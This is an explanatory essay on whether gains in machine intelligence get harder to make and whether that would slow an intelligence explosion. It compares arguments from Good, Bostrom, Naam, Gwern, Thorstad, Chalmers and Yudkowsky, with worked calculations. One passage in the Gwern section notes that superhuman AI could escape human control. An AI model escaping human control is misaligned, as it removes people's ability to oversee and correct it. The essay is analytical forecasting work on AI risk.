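# Are gains in intelligence hard to come by, and would that slow an intelligence explosion?

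## What a qualitative gain in intelligence is, and what would count as an explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical sharp speed-up in the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems would do the research that leads to better AI systems, which would do that research even faster, and years of progress would happen in months or less. Whether this could happen depends largely on how hard it is to increase intelligence. If each improvement takes much more work than the last, even a huge and capable research workforce might only keep progress steady.

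AI already does some of this work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, mentions AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for newer systems. When AI systems help build better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The paper uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense recursive self-improvement has begun, and an explosion is one possible result.

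### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
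4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The fourth step doesn't follow directly from the third. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good assumes, without saying so, that the process repeats, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. For machine intelligence to far surpass ours, a machine that is better than its designers must also be able to build one that is better than itself by about as much.

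Whether there is an explosion depends on the size of each gain, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is one unit more intelligent than the people who built it. If every later machine is also one unit more intelligent than its maker, the tenth machine is ten units above the people. If each gain is instead half the previous one, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and no machine ever gets two units above the people. Every machine in this second series is still more intelligent than the one before, so Good's first three steps all hold, but there is no explosion. Even equal gains would not amount to an explosion if each one took twice as long to find as the last.

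The first machine is a better designer than the people who made it, which makes the hidden step more plausible. But its job is also harder, because they only needed to build something better than a person, while it needs to build something better than itself. Good's premises don't settle whether the machine's greater skill is enough for the harder job.

### Faster, more, or better

"More intelligent" can mean several things, some of which are much easier to get from a computer than others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms a superhuman intellect could take.

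A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. Running at ten thousand times the speed of the original, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Physical events would seem slow to such a mind, and Bostrom describes a dropped teacup taking hours to fall to the carpet. A researcher thinking at that speed would therefore find experiments painfully slow.

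A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Companies and academic fields are small-scale versions. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, uses the retailer Target as an example. When somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, one employee responds at the speed of one person. The company used its larger intelligence earlier, perhaps over months or years, to develop the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. Collectives do best on work that splits into parts, and they lose time to communication. In another example from the notes, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

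A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee given a century, or a thousand chimpanzees given a year, would not work out why the moon causes tides.

*Quality superintelligence*, an online wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, defines this last form as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", without making clear what "qualitatively" means. More precisely, a qualitative gain lets a system solve problems it could not solve before, even with as much time and as many copies as were practical. Solving the same problems faster or more cheaply is not a qualitative gain.

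The word "practical" matters because a person with enough paper and time could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so in principle people can already compute whatever a machine can. Most of it would take them longer than the age of the universe. What is practical also depends on the size of the workforce, which makes the boundary a little imprecise. A million copies of a system might solve a problem in a year that a hundred copies could not, without any qualitative gain.

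Bostrom argues that the three forms are good at different tasks at first, but that any of them could in time produce the others. A very large number of fast researchers of ordinary ability, for example, might discover how to build a more intelligent one. Whether they would, and how long it would take, are separate questions.

### What research can do for an AI workforce

Suppose a company has an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher. Research could then give the company more copies of the system, or make the copies faster, cheaper or more intelligent.

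The easiest gain is to run more copies of an AI researcher. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, estimates that training a model takes about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running one. The figure is rough, because the computing power a copy uses depends on how long it runs, but it implies that a company that has just trained an AI researcher already owns the machines to run a great many copies. Better chips can make each copy faster. More efficient software reduces the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Only making each copy more intelligent can bring a qualitative gain in the individual researcher, and this can be done through better training methods or changes to the software that gives a model tools and instructions.

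Software efficiency is how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing power produces. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of its AI researcher. Someone finds a way to run the same system with half the computation, which doubles software efficiency and lets the company run 20,000 copies on the same chips. The company then buys more chips, until it has three times as many as it started with, and runs 60,000 copies. Effective compute has grown sixfold, with a factor of two from software and a factor of three from hardware, but each copy is exactly as intelligent as it was at the start.

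The company could also use its sixfold gain to train a larger model, in the hope that it will be more intelligent. How much more intelligent it would be is one of the main points in dispute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes an explosion of efficiency, which multiplies AI labour, from an explosion of intelligence itself. The paper treats the efficiency explosion as a rough lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could also work on raising their own intelligence. But it also suggests that even unlimited computing power might leave current kinds of system weak in fields where no algorithm can rate the quality of an answer, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks where an algorithm can.

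### Effort against resistance

Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by the problem's resistance to that effort ("recalcitrance"). *Superintelligence 6*, from the same series of reading-group notes, observes that this ratio is true by definition, so it can't show by itself that improvement will be fast. To predict the speed, one would have to find out how large the effort and the resistance are.

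Bostrom expected the effort to rise steeply, because human-level AI would attract money and attention, and the AI's own work would then come to outweigh everybody else's. He expected the resistance to fall, or at least hold steady, around human level. One last insight might make everything else work, a human-level machine could quickly read the whole internet, and its owners could buy it more hardware. A commenter on the notes asked why a machine would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. The objection has since proved right for language models, which learn from a large part of the internet long before they can do a researcher's job.

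The notes also reconstruct Bostrom's argument in ten steps, one of which is that resistance "will not grow much" on the way from a self-improving system to a superintelligent one. They cite pages of the book for the claim that effort will climb but none for this step, which is the same gap as in Good's argument.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out what happens if the assumption fails. He assumed that effort grows linearly with intelligence, because a system puts part of its ability into improving itself. With constant resistance, intelligence then grows exponentially. If resistance also rises linearly with intelligence, the two cancel out in the long run and the system improves by about the same amount each year. Benthall gives a reason to expect rising resistance, which is that a system makes the easy discoveries first and has to search harder for the rest. His claim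 that Bostrom overlooked this possibility is not quite fair. Bostrom did expect steeply diminishing returns from some other routes to greater intelligence, such as public health and diet, but he didn't expect them to set in early for AI.

A simplified calculation shows how widely outcomes can vary. A system starts at level 1, its effort always equals its level, and each year its level rises by its effort divided by the resistance.

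| Resistance | Level after 5 years | Level after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Square root of the level | 10 | 31 |
| Equal to the level | 6 | 11 |
| Square of the level | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Effort grows with intelligence in every row, and the rows differ only in how fast resistance grows. In each of the last three rows, smarter systems do more research and research gets harder, yet after ten years those rows range from level 4.8 to level 31. Showing that either happens therefore settles little. The dispute is over whether effort or resistance grows faster, and by how much.

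Benthall calls the exponential case an explosion, which is too generous if an explosion means a sharp speed-up. In the top row, the level of intelligence doubles every year throughout. If human researchers were already doubling it every year, handing the work to AI did not speed it up. For growth to speed up, either AI researchers must supply far more effort than people did, or the ratio of effort to resistance must grow faster than intelligence. The table also assumes that intelligence can be measured in units, but there is no agreed unit. Partly for this reason, recent work in economics often replaces the ratio with an equation for research progress that tracks software efficiency.

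### When, how fast and how far

People discussing the "timing" of an intelligence explosion tend to conflate when it starts, how fast it goes, and how far it gets.

The start of an intelligence explosion depends on when AI does enough of the research for its own improvements to matter. Bostrom calls the decisive point "crossover", beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions. A calculation in *Superintelligence 6* suggests how far from crossover a useful tool can be. If Google makes its search 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. There may be no sharp starting point. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a slow ramp-up is more likely, with AI becoming a little more useful to AI research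 at each stage. *The coming technological singularity*, a 1993 essay by the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, quotes Good as thinking that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is little evidence about what would happen once an explosion started.

Bostrom called a transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about a feedback loop that would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, because AI had automated most research and development. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely. The survey's definition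 covers technology in general, so an explosion confined to AI could happen without meeting it.

Mathematicians often reserve the word "explosive" for growth whose rate keeps rising, which may be too strict a standard. If AI made AI research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed at ten, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring as much progress as humans used to make in a decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts even this as dangerously fast. The paper also stresses how long each loop takes, from one system to the better one it helps to build. Some loops, such as rewriting the instructions around a model, take seconds. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. If the important loops can't get much shorter, growth could be very fast and still settle at some maximum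 rate.

How far an explosion gets depends on where the improvements run out. There may be limits to what any mind can work out, because some knowledge requires experiments and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Progress could stop much earlier than that, because silicon chips or neural networks reach their own limits, or because there is too little training data in fields where people have written little down. An explosion might therefore start soon and run very fast but end at systems only moderately better than the best human researchers, while one that started decades later could go much further.

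Most views on whether the difficulty of increasing intelligence would slow an explosion fall into three groups. The first holds that each more intelligent mind is harder to build than the last, so the difficulty rises as fast as the research effort and gains come gradually. The second holds that large gains in intelligence stay easy to make, so even a modest research effort could produce them quickly. The third holds that the difficulty does rise, but that very many AI researchers working fast and in parallel would more than make up for it.

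## The case that each more intelligent mind is harder to build than the last

Good's argument did not specify how much each machine would improve on its maker. People who expect gradual progress think each gain would be harder to get than the last. A 2022 online post called a version of this view the "hard intelligence hypothesis", but the view is older.

### Naam's arithmetic

The science-fiction novelist Ramez Naam put numbers on this view in a 2014 guest post on Charlie Stross's blog, answering Vinge's prediction that machines would create still more intelligent machines on ever shorter timescales. The updated version of the post, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that most interesting problems are non-linear, so a problem twice as large takes more than twice the work. In chemistry, for example, simulating a molecule exactly is hopeless beyond a few electrons, so chemists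 use approximations, and even the fastest of these need computation that grows as the square of the problem's size. Naam supposes, by analogy, that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design.

In the original post, Naam concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Self-improvement would then fail at the first attempt. Gwern quotes the post in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay replying to arguments of this kind.

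The 70% figure can't be right, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent, as Gwern points out. It also contradicts Naam's own example, in which a team with a design capacity of 1 built a mind of intelligence 2. The figure would be 70% if the team had built a mind of intelligence 1. An AI with twice the team's capacity could then handle twice the difficulty, and because difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, it would build a mind of √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. Naam had divided by √2 where he should have multiplied. Reddit commenters, including ChickenOfDoom and Drachefly, discussed the mistake, and one of them reported that Naam had acknowledged it under his original post.

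With the mistake corrected, the team can handle a difficulty of 4, since it built a mind with an intelligence of 2. The AI has twice the team's capacity, so it can handle a difficulty of 8 and builds a mind of √8, or 2.83. That mind builds one of 3.36, and later minds approach 4 without passing it. Naam's updated post includes these corrected gains, 40% for the first successor and 19% for the next, "topping out at an overall doubling" of the first machine's intelligence. This claim is weaker than the original because every machine now improves on its maker.

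Naam gives figures only for an exponent of 2, but under the same rule, other exponents produce very different ceilings. In every row below, the team has a capacity of 1 and the first AI has an intelligence of 2.

| Difficulty grows as | First successor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | 4 | None |
| Intelligence to the power 1.1 | 3.76 | 2,048 |
| Intelligence to the power 1.5 | 3.17 | 8 |
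| The square of intelligence | 2.83 | 4 |
| The cube of intelligence | 2.52 | 2.83 |

If difficulty grows as the 1.1 power of intelligence, the gains still shrink and converge, as they do with the square, but the resulting mind is about two thousand times as capable as the team. Naam allows that a difficulty "very close" to linear might permit a takeoff. His conclusion therefore depends on an exponent borrowed from chemistry, and the difficulty of simulating molecules doesn't show that the same exponent applies to designing minds.

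Gwern also argues that growth in intelligence doesn't have to continue forever to matter, and that neither Good nor Vinge required it to. Machine intelligence could level off at a point far above ours and still escape our control.

### Starting from scratch

Naam's ceiling also assumes that every machine has the same time and computing power to design its successor. Gwern objects that a capable AI could obtain more of both. A mind with an intelligence of 4 can only reproduce its own level within the standard budget, but with twice as long it could build a mind of 5.66. Two copies that worked together without loss could do the same in the standard time. A growing budget therefore raises the ceiling. Gwern suggests restating the relationship to say that each doubling of intelligence takes steeply more computation than the one before.

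In the calculation, each AI also designs its successor from scratch, although a real one could start from its own design and the research behind it. If earlier work counts towards the total, and difficulty still grows as the square of intelligence, the series after 2 is 3.46, 5.09, 6.80, 8.57. It no longer has a ceiling. The gains level off at about 2 units per generation, a shrinking percentage of the total. Benthall found the same steady growth when he let resistance rise in proportion to intelligence.

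This version of the argument is better than Naam's. It implies that progress continues at a roughly constant rate, as researchers become more capable and their problems become harder. It also doesn't assume that machines lose the knowledge their makers had.

### Hard problems that get solved anyway

In a follow-up post, also quoted by Gwern, Naam suggested that the difficulty of raising intelligence might grow exponentially, so that each added unit multiplies the work. He pointed to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The time needed to find the exact answer by any known method can grow exponentially with the number of cities.

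Gwern replies that results of this kind concern exact solutions in the worst case, and that practical work seldom involves the worst case or requires an exact solution. Researchers have found the shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An AI designing a successor would similarly need only a better mind, not the best possible one. Protein folding, another of Naam's examples of a hard problem, has since become much easier. Gwern mentions AlphaFold 2, an AI system that learned to predict the shapes of proteins from known examples instead of simulating the physics. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold made an argument similar to Naam's, that some mathematics will always be too complex for computers. Gwern answers that chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, and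 programs already play both better than any person.

Gwern adds that two agents facing the same difficulty curve can still differ greatly in speed because of constant factors, such as better code or specialised chips, which complexity theory leaves out by design. If difficulty grows as the square of a problem's size, a machine a hundred times faster can tackle a problem ten times as large. If difficulty doubles with every added unit, the same machine gains fewer than seven units. Constant factors are therefore a good answer to Naam's main example but do little to answer his exponential case.

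Nobody has shown which curve describes the design of minds. Gwern concludes that complexity theory proves at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, which seems fair. We therefore still have to look at the history of research to find out how quickly research gets harder.

### More to learn and less to find

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made an argument from that history three years before Naam. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected progress to accelerate. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his forecast that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its early years. Allen and Greaves (2011) answered in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that science meets a "complexity brake". As researchers understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge,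 and their theories have to cover more complications. Their main example was the brain, because closer study keeps revealing more variation among its parts.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, summarizes the argument this way. Human-level AI needs suitable software, and writing it requires a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. The understanding is unlikely to arrive by 2045. Allen and Greaves thought nobody could write the software without a deep science of cognition. That premise now looks weak, because today's language models do a great deal of intellectual work and their builders had no such science. The complexity brake could still slow AI research itself, as the methods multiply and each researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier.

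The philosopher David Thorstad separates two causes that the complexity brake combines. One is the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a researcher must learn and remember. Thorstad (2024) grants in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that AI systems handle large amounts of knowledge well, so they might escape much of this burden. The other cause is the fishing-out effect, in which each improvement is harder to find because the easier ones have been found. Someone fishing in a pond catches the easy fish first, then waits longer and longer for the rest. A better angler would catch more, but the easy fish would still be gone. Thorstad argues that fishing-out comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so handing the research to AI doesn't remove it.

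His evidence comes from several industries. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, only by spending far more on labour and equipment.

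Naam also regards companies as superhuman intelligences already working to improve themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processors to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones, yet the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant. According to Thorstad's figures, even that steady pace required far more research effort over time. But Intel's feedback loop was only partly closed, because better chips improved the engineers' tools but not the engineers. An AI researcher that built a better AI researcher would improve the engineer as well. Intel's history is therefore good evidence that feedback need not produce an explosion, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI replaced the people in the loop.

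### Did Bostrom misread Moore's law?

Thorstad uses the same figures against Bostrom, who had suggested that resistance to improvement might fall as a system becomes more capable. Bostrom asked readers to suppose that roughly constant research effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every eighteen months. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last, so under constant effort each added unit would require less effort than the one before. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, and that hardware became harder to improve.

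This correction matters less than he supposes. The eighteenfold fall in productivity concerns percentage growth, whereas Bostrom's resistance is the effort needed to add one more unit. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three millionfold. The number added each year grew by a similar factor, far more than the eighteenfold rise in effort. So although doubling the number of transistors got harder, adding a million more got much easier, and resistance in Bostrom's sense fell.

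Thorstad's further claim that transistors are a bad measure of intelligence does weaken Bostrom's argument. A chip with a million times as many transistors doesn't make a computer a million times as intelligent, so the low price of transistors doesn't show that intelligence is easy to increase.

Thorstad also finds Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low resistance insufficient. He considers more reading and better hardware plausible improvements, but argues that Bostrom doesn't show the gains would continue for long, and that the idea of one last insight only restates the hope that gains will come easily. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers's thesis that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. He says the evidence for it comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

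### How long the growth would have to last

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Chalmers, for instance, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This hypothesis is more demanding than an intelligence explosion defined as years of progress within months.

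At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even with a doubling every two years, it takes twenty years. Bostrom's model with falling resistance reaches a thousandfold increase within eighteen months, but only because growth in the model keeps accelerating towards infinity.

Thorstad thinks claims this strong start out improbable, so they need unusually good evidence, and it isn't enough to show that nothing rules them out. Rapid growth often slows. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by the end of the century.

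That standard is sensible for a claim about sustained growth, but it has little bearing on a shorter burst. Thorstad accepts that early research often has constant or increasing returns, and that fishing-out may be no great threat to progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Both concessions are compatible with an explosion that ends after a few doublings.

In the abstract of his working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad called the hypothesis's growth assumptions implausible, but in the abstract of the published version he calls them "undersupported", which fits his arguments better. He shows that Bostrom and Chalmers haven't made their case, and he gives reasons to expect growth to slow at some point, but he doesn't estimate when.

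### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A research process can only go as fast as its slowest necessary part, even if plenty of good ideas remain. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If AI makes nine hours of a ten-hour job instantaneous, the job still takes an hour, so it can never go more than ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. Thorstad expects some parts of AI development to be hard to speed up, particularly mining materials, building factories and supplying energy. He also wonders whether much-studied software such as search algorithms and neural networks might already be close to the best achievable performance, though he gives no evidence that it is.

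Thorstad writes in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, since even a speed-up that stopped at tenfold would be dangerously fast. A bottleneck rules out an explosion only if the part that can't be sped up is a large share of the work. If half of a ten-hour job can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than twice as fast.

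Physical limits take effect more slowly and are harder to avoid. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, a size at which quantum effects start to interfere with them, and packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove with current designs. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any path to better AI will eventually meet such obstacles, and that getting around them will take time.

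All of these examples concern hardware. Research that gets more capability out of existing chips doesn't need smaller transistors, although it will have limits of its own. Gwern adds that nobody has yet come near the limit on how much computing can be done on Earth, so building more machines of the present kind may still add a lot of computing power. Physical constraints make it very likely that growth will eventually end, but they would slow the early part of an explosion only if the important ones are already close.

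### Exponential inputs and linear results

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a study by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 millionfold, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises by a fixed amount each time computing power doubles, then intelligence can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially.

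This is a problem for anyone who expects a large rise in effective compute to bring an equally large rise in the intelligence of each system. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and says none had done so when he wrote. But whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale, at least in chess. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

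Gwern uses chess to show that a modest advantage can be decisive. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and a leading program of 2016 was rated 3358, so the program would be expected to score about 94% against him in a single game. Its chance of winning a five-game match would be about 99.8%, because small advantages accumulate. Gwern sees the same pattern in animals. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before, but humans still came to control the planet.

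These examples are evidence against the claim that diminishing returns would make superhuman AI unimportant, but not against the claim that it would arrive gradually. Carlsen's defeat shows how much an existing gap in skill matters, but not how much work it would take to open another. To judge whether an explosion is likely, we should compare the work needed to build a more intelligent AI researcher with the extra research it would do. A small gain in intelligence could be worth the work if it made the researcher much more productive, but winning at chess isn't evidence that it would.

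### More copies instead of better minds

William Hertling, also a novelist, accepted most of Naam's argument in a 2014 reply. He agreed that AI would not reach superhuman levels within days or weeks, and added a practical reason. Suppose the first human-level AI runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Testing each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and another hour of checking that nothing else has got worse. The AI can't run many tests in parallel because it already needs all those computers for itself, so one round of tests takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years.

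The delay comes from a shortage of machines, so adding machines shortens it. With enough hardware to run ten tests at once, Hertling's round would take fifty days.

Hertling expected hardware to improve in this way. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, an AI that at first needs 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Ten thousand computers could then run 10,000 copies, or a single copy at up to 10,000 times the speed. He took chess as a precedent, since there are few very strong human players but millions of computers can run the best chess program. He concluded that a civilisation of fast artificial minds could follow the first one within twenty years, even if none was more intelligent than the original.

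His timetable relies on Moore's law continuing, which Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt, and twenty years is too slow for an intelligence explosion. But Hertling identified the main gap in Naam's argument. The difficulty of building a better mind limits how intelligent each machine is, but doesn't by itself limit how many machines there are. Naam observed that the first smarter-than-human AI would be no match for the tens of thousands of people who built it. That would stop being true once there were enough copies of the AI.

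### What the position predicts

If each mind is harder to build than the last, gains in intelligence should continue, but each should take longer or require more resources than the one before. For example, in the version of Naam's calculation in which earlier work counts, difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, so each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the previous doubling. The researcher doing the work is about twice as capable, so it takes about twice as long. If the number of researchers also doubles each time, the doublings arrive at a steady pace. If the number quadruples each time, they arrive faster and faster, even though the work is getting harder at the rate Naam supposed.

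Steady or even accelerating progress is therefore no evidence against the position if research effort also rose, as it did for computer chips. Equal proportional gains would count against it if they kept arriving at the same pace or faster while the number of researchers, their ability and their computing power stayed the same.

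## The case that large gains in intelligence come cheaply

On the opposite view, a system somewhat more intelligent than its makers could build a successor that is better by about the same proportion, and so on for many generations. Under Naam's rule, this happens if the difficulty of making further gains rises no faster than intelligence. Most of the evidence for this view comes from outside AI, particularly from human evolution and the brain.

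### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restated Good's argument with its hidden step in the open. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" stands for a machine as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
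2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. The dates are deliberately cautious, and many people who expect an explosion would say years where he says decades.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

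The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if it is easy to improve in ways that yield more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has the same drawback, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers now use it to make the leading AI systems, which supports the premise.

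The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some amount. If each system can then build one that exceeds it by at least the same amount, the gains add up to AI++. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

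The thesis only has to hold until systems reach AI++. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, that takes 49 generations if each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, or seven if each is twice as intelligent. The thesis also only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

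The thesis can also be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another, as Chalmers acknowledges. He therefore restricts it to scales that roughly match our intuitions, and offers a version that doesn't need a single scale. This version requires an ability that improves itself, such as programming, since better programmers may write AI systems that program better still. That ability must also correlate with others we care about, such as scientific reasoning. He says it is an open question how closely such abilities correlate in machines.

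Even if the thesis is true, progress could be slow. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 online post ("foom" is slang for an explosive take-off), treats proportional gains as compound interest. It describes an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined, who have already worked on its software for eighty years. In its first year, the AI adds one year of research to those eighty, a gain of 1.25%. At that rate, its software takes more than fifty years to double in quality. Nobody knows whether software quality rises in proportion to years of research, so the figure isn't a forecast. But an explosion needs a high rate of return as well as proportional gains.

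### The obstacles Chalmers lists

Chalmers also lists structural obstacles that could make his argument fail. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation. He thinks an upper limit near the human level would be a surprising coincidence, because evolution would have had to reach it only recently. He considers shrinking gains the most serious of the three obstacles.

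His answer to shrinking gains is that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would not have. The comparison shows that talent matters a great deal in design, but not that a designer can keep making minds better than its own, because Turing's computers were not more intelligent than Turing. Thorstad's complaint that such evidence comes from the earliest days of computing also applies here.

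Chalmers's second answer is that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor takes two years to build, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Within four years, speed and intelligence would both pass any finite level if the laws of physics allowed it. But the acceleration comes entirely from the gains in speed. If speed stayed constant, each 10% gain in intelligence would take two years, and a hundredfold gain would take almost a century.

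The other obstacles have less to do with how hard it is to increase intelligence. An AI's programming ability might improve without its other abilities improving, resources might run out, or people or AI systems might choose not to build a successor. Chalmers thinks such a choice is the most likely reason an intelligence explosion wouldn't happen.

### Reinvesting intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted to replace the proportionality thesis with a measurable rate of return. He asked how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that split caused, on average, k more to split. Such a reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially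 if k is above 1.

Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each round takes therefore matters as much as the return on it. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that intelligence behaves like uranium.

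He describes three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle.** The return on work grows only as its logarithm. An AI that puts in a million units of work gets back about 14, and reinvesting those raises the next return by about one part in a million. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.
- **Combustion.** The return is slightly above what is needed to keep growth going, as it has been in the world economy. AI gradually speeds up growth until the economy doubles every month to every year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
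- **Explosion.** The return is high and the loop is short. An AI rewrites its own software or obtains far more computing power within a short time, without waiting for new chip factories.

In the explosion scenario, the AI solves protein structure prediction and uses the solution to build molecular machines. AlphaFold 2 became very good at predicting protein structures without any intelligence explosion, so narrow tools can achieve some of what takes a far more intelligent machine in the scenario.

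*Why AI may not foom* sorts possible software improvements from easiest to hardest and groups them so that each group doubles the AI's intelligence. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each group takes twice as much work as the last, an AI that is twice as intelligent finishes it in the same time, so every doubling takes a year. If each takes three times as much work, the doublings take 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 years. If each takes one and a half times as much, they take 1, 0.75 and 0.56 years, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. The case for easy gains therefore allows each doubling to be harder than the last, as long as it is less than twice as hard.

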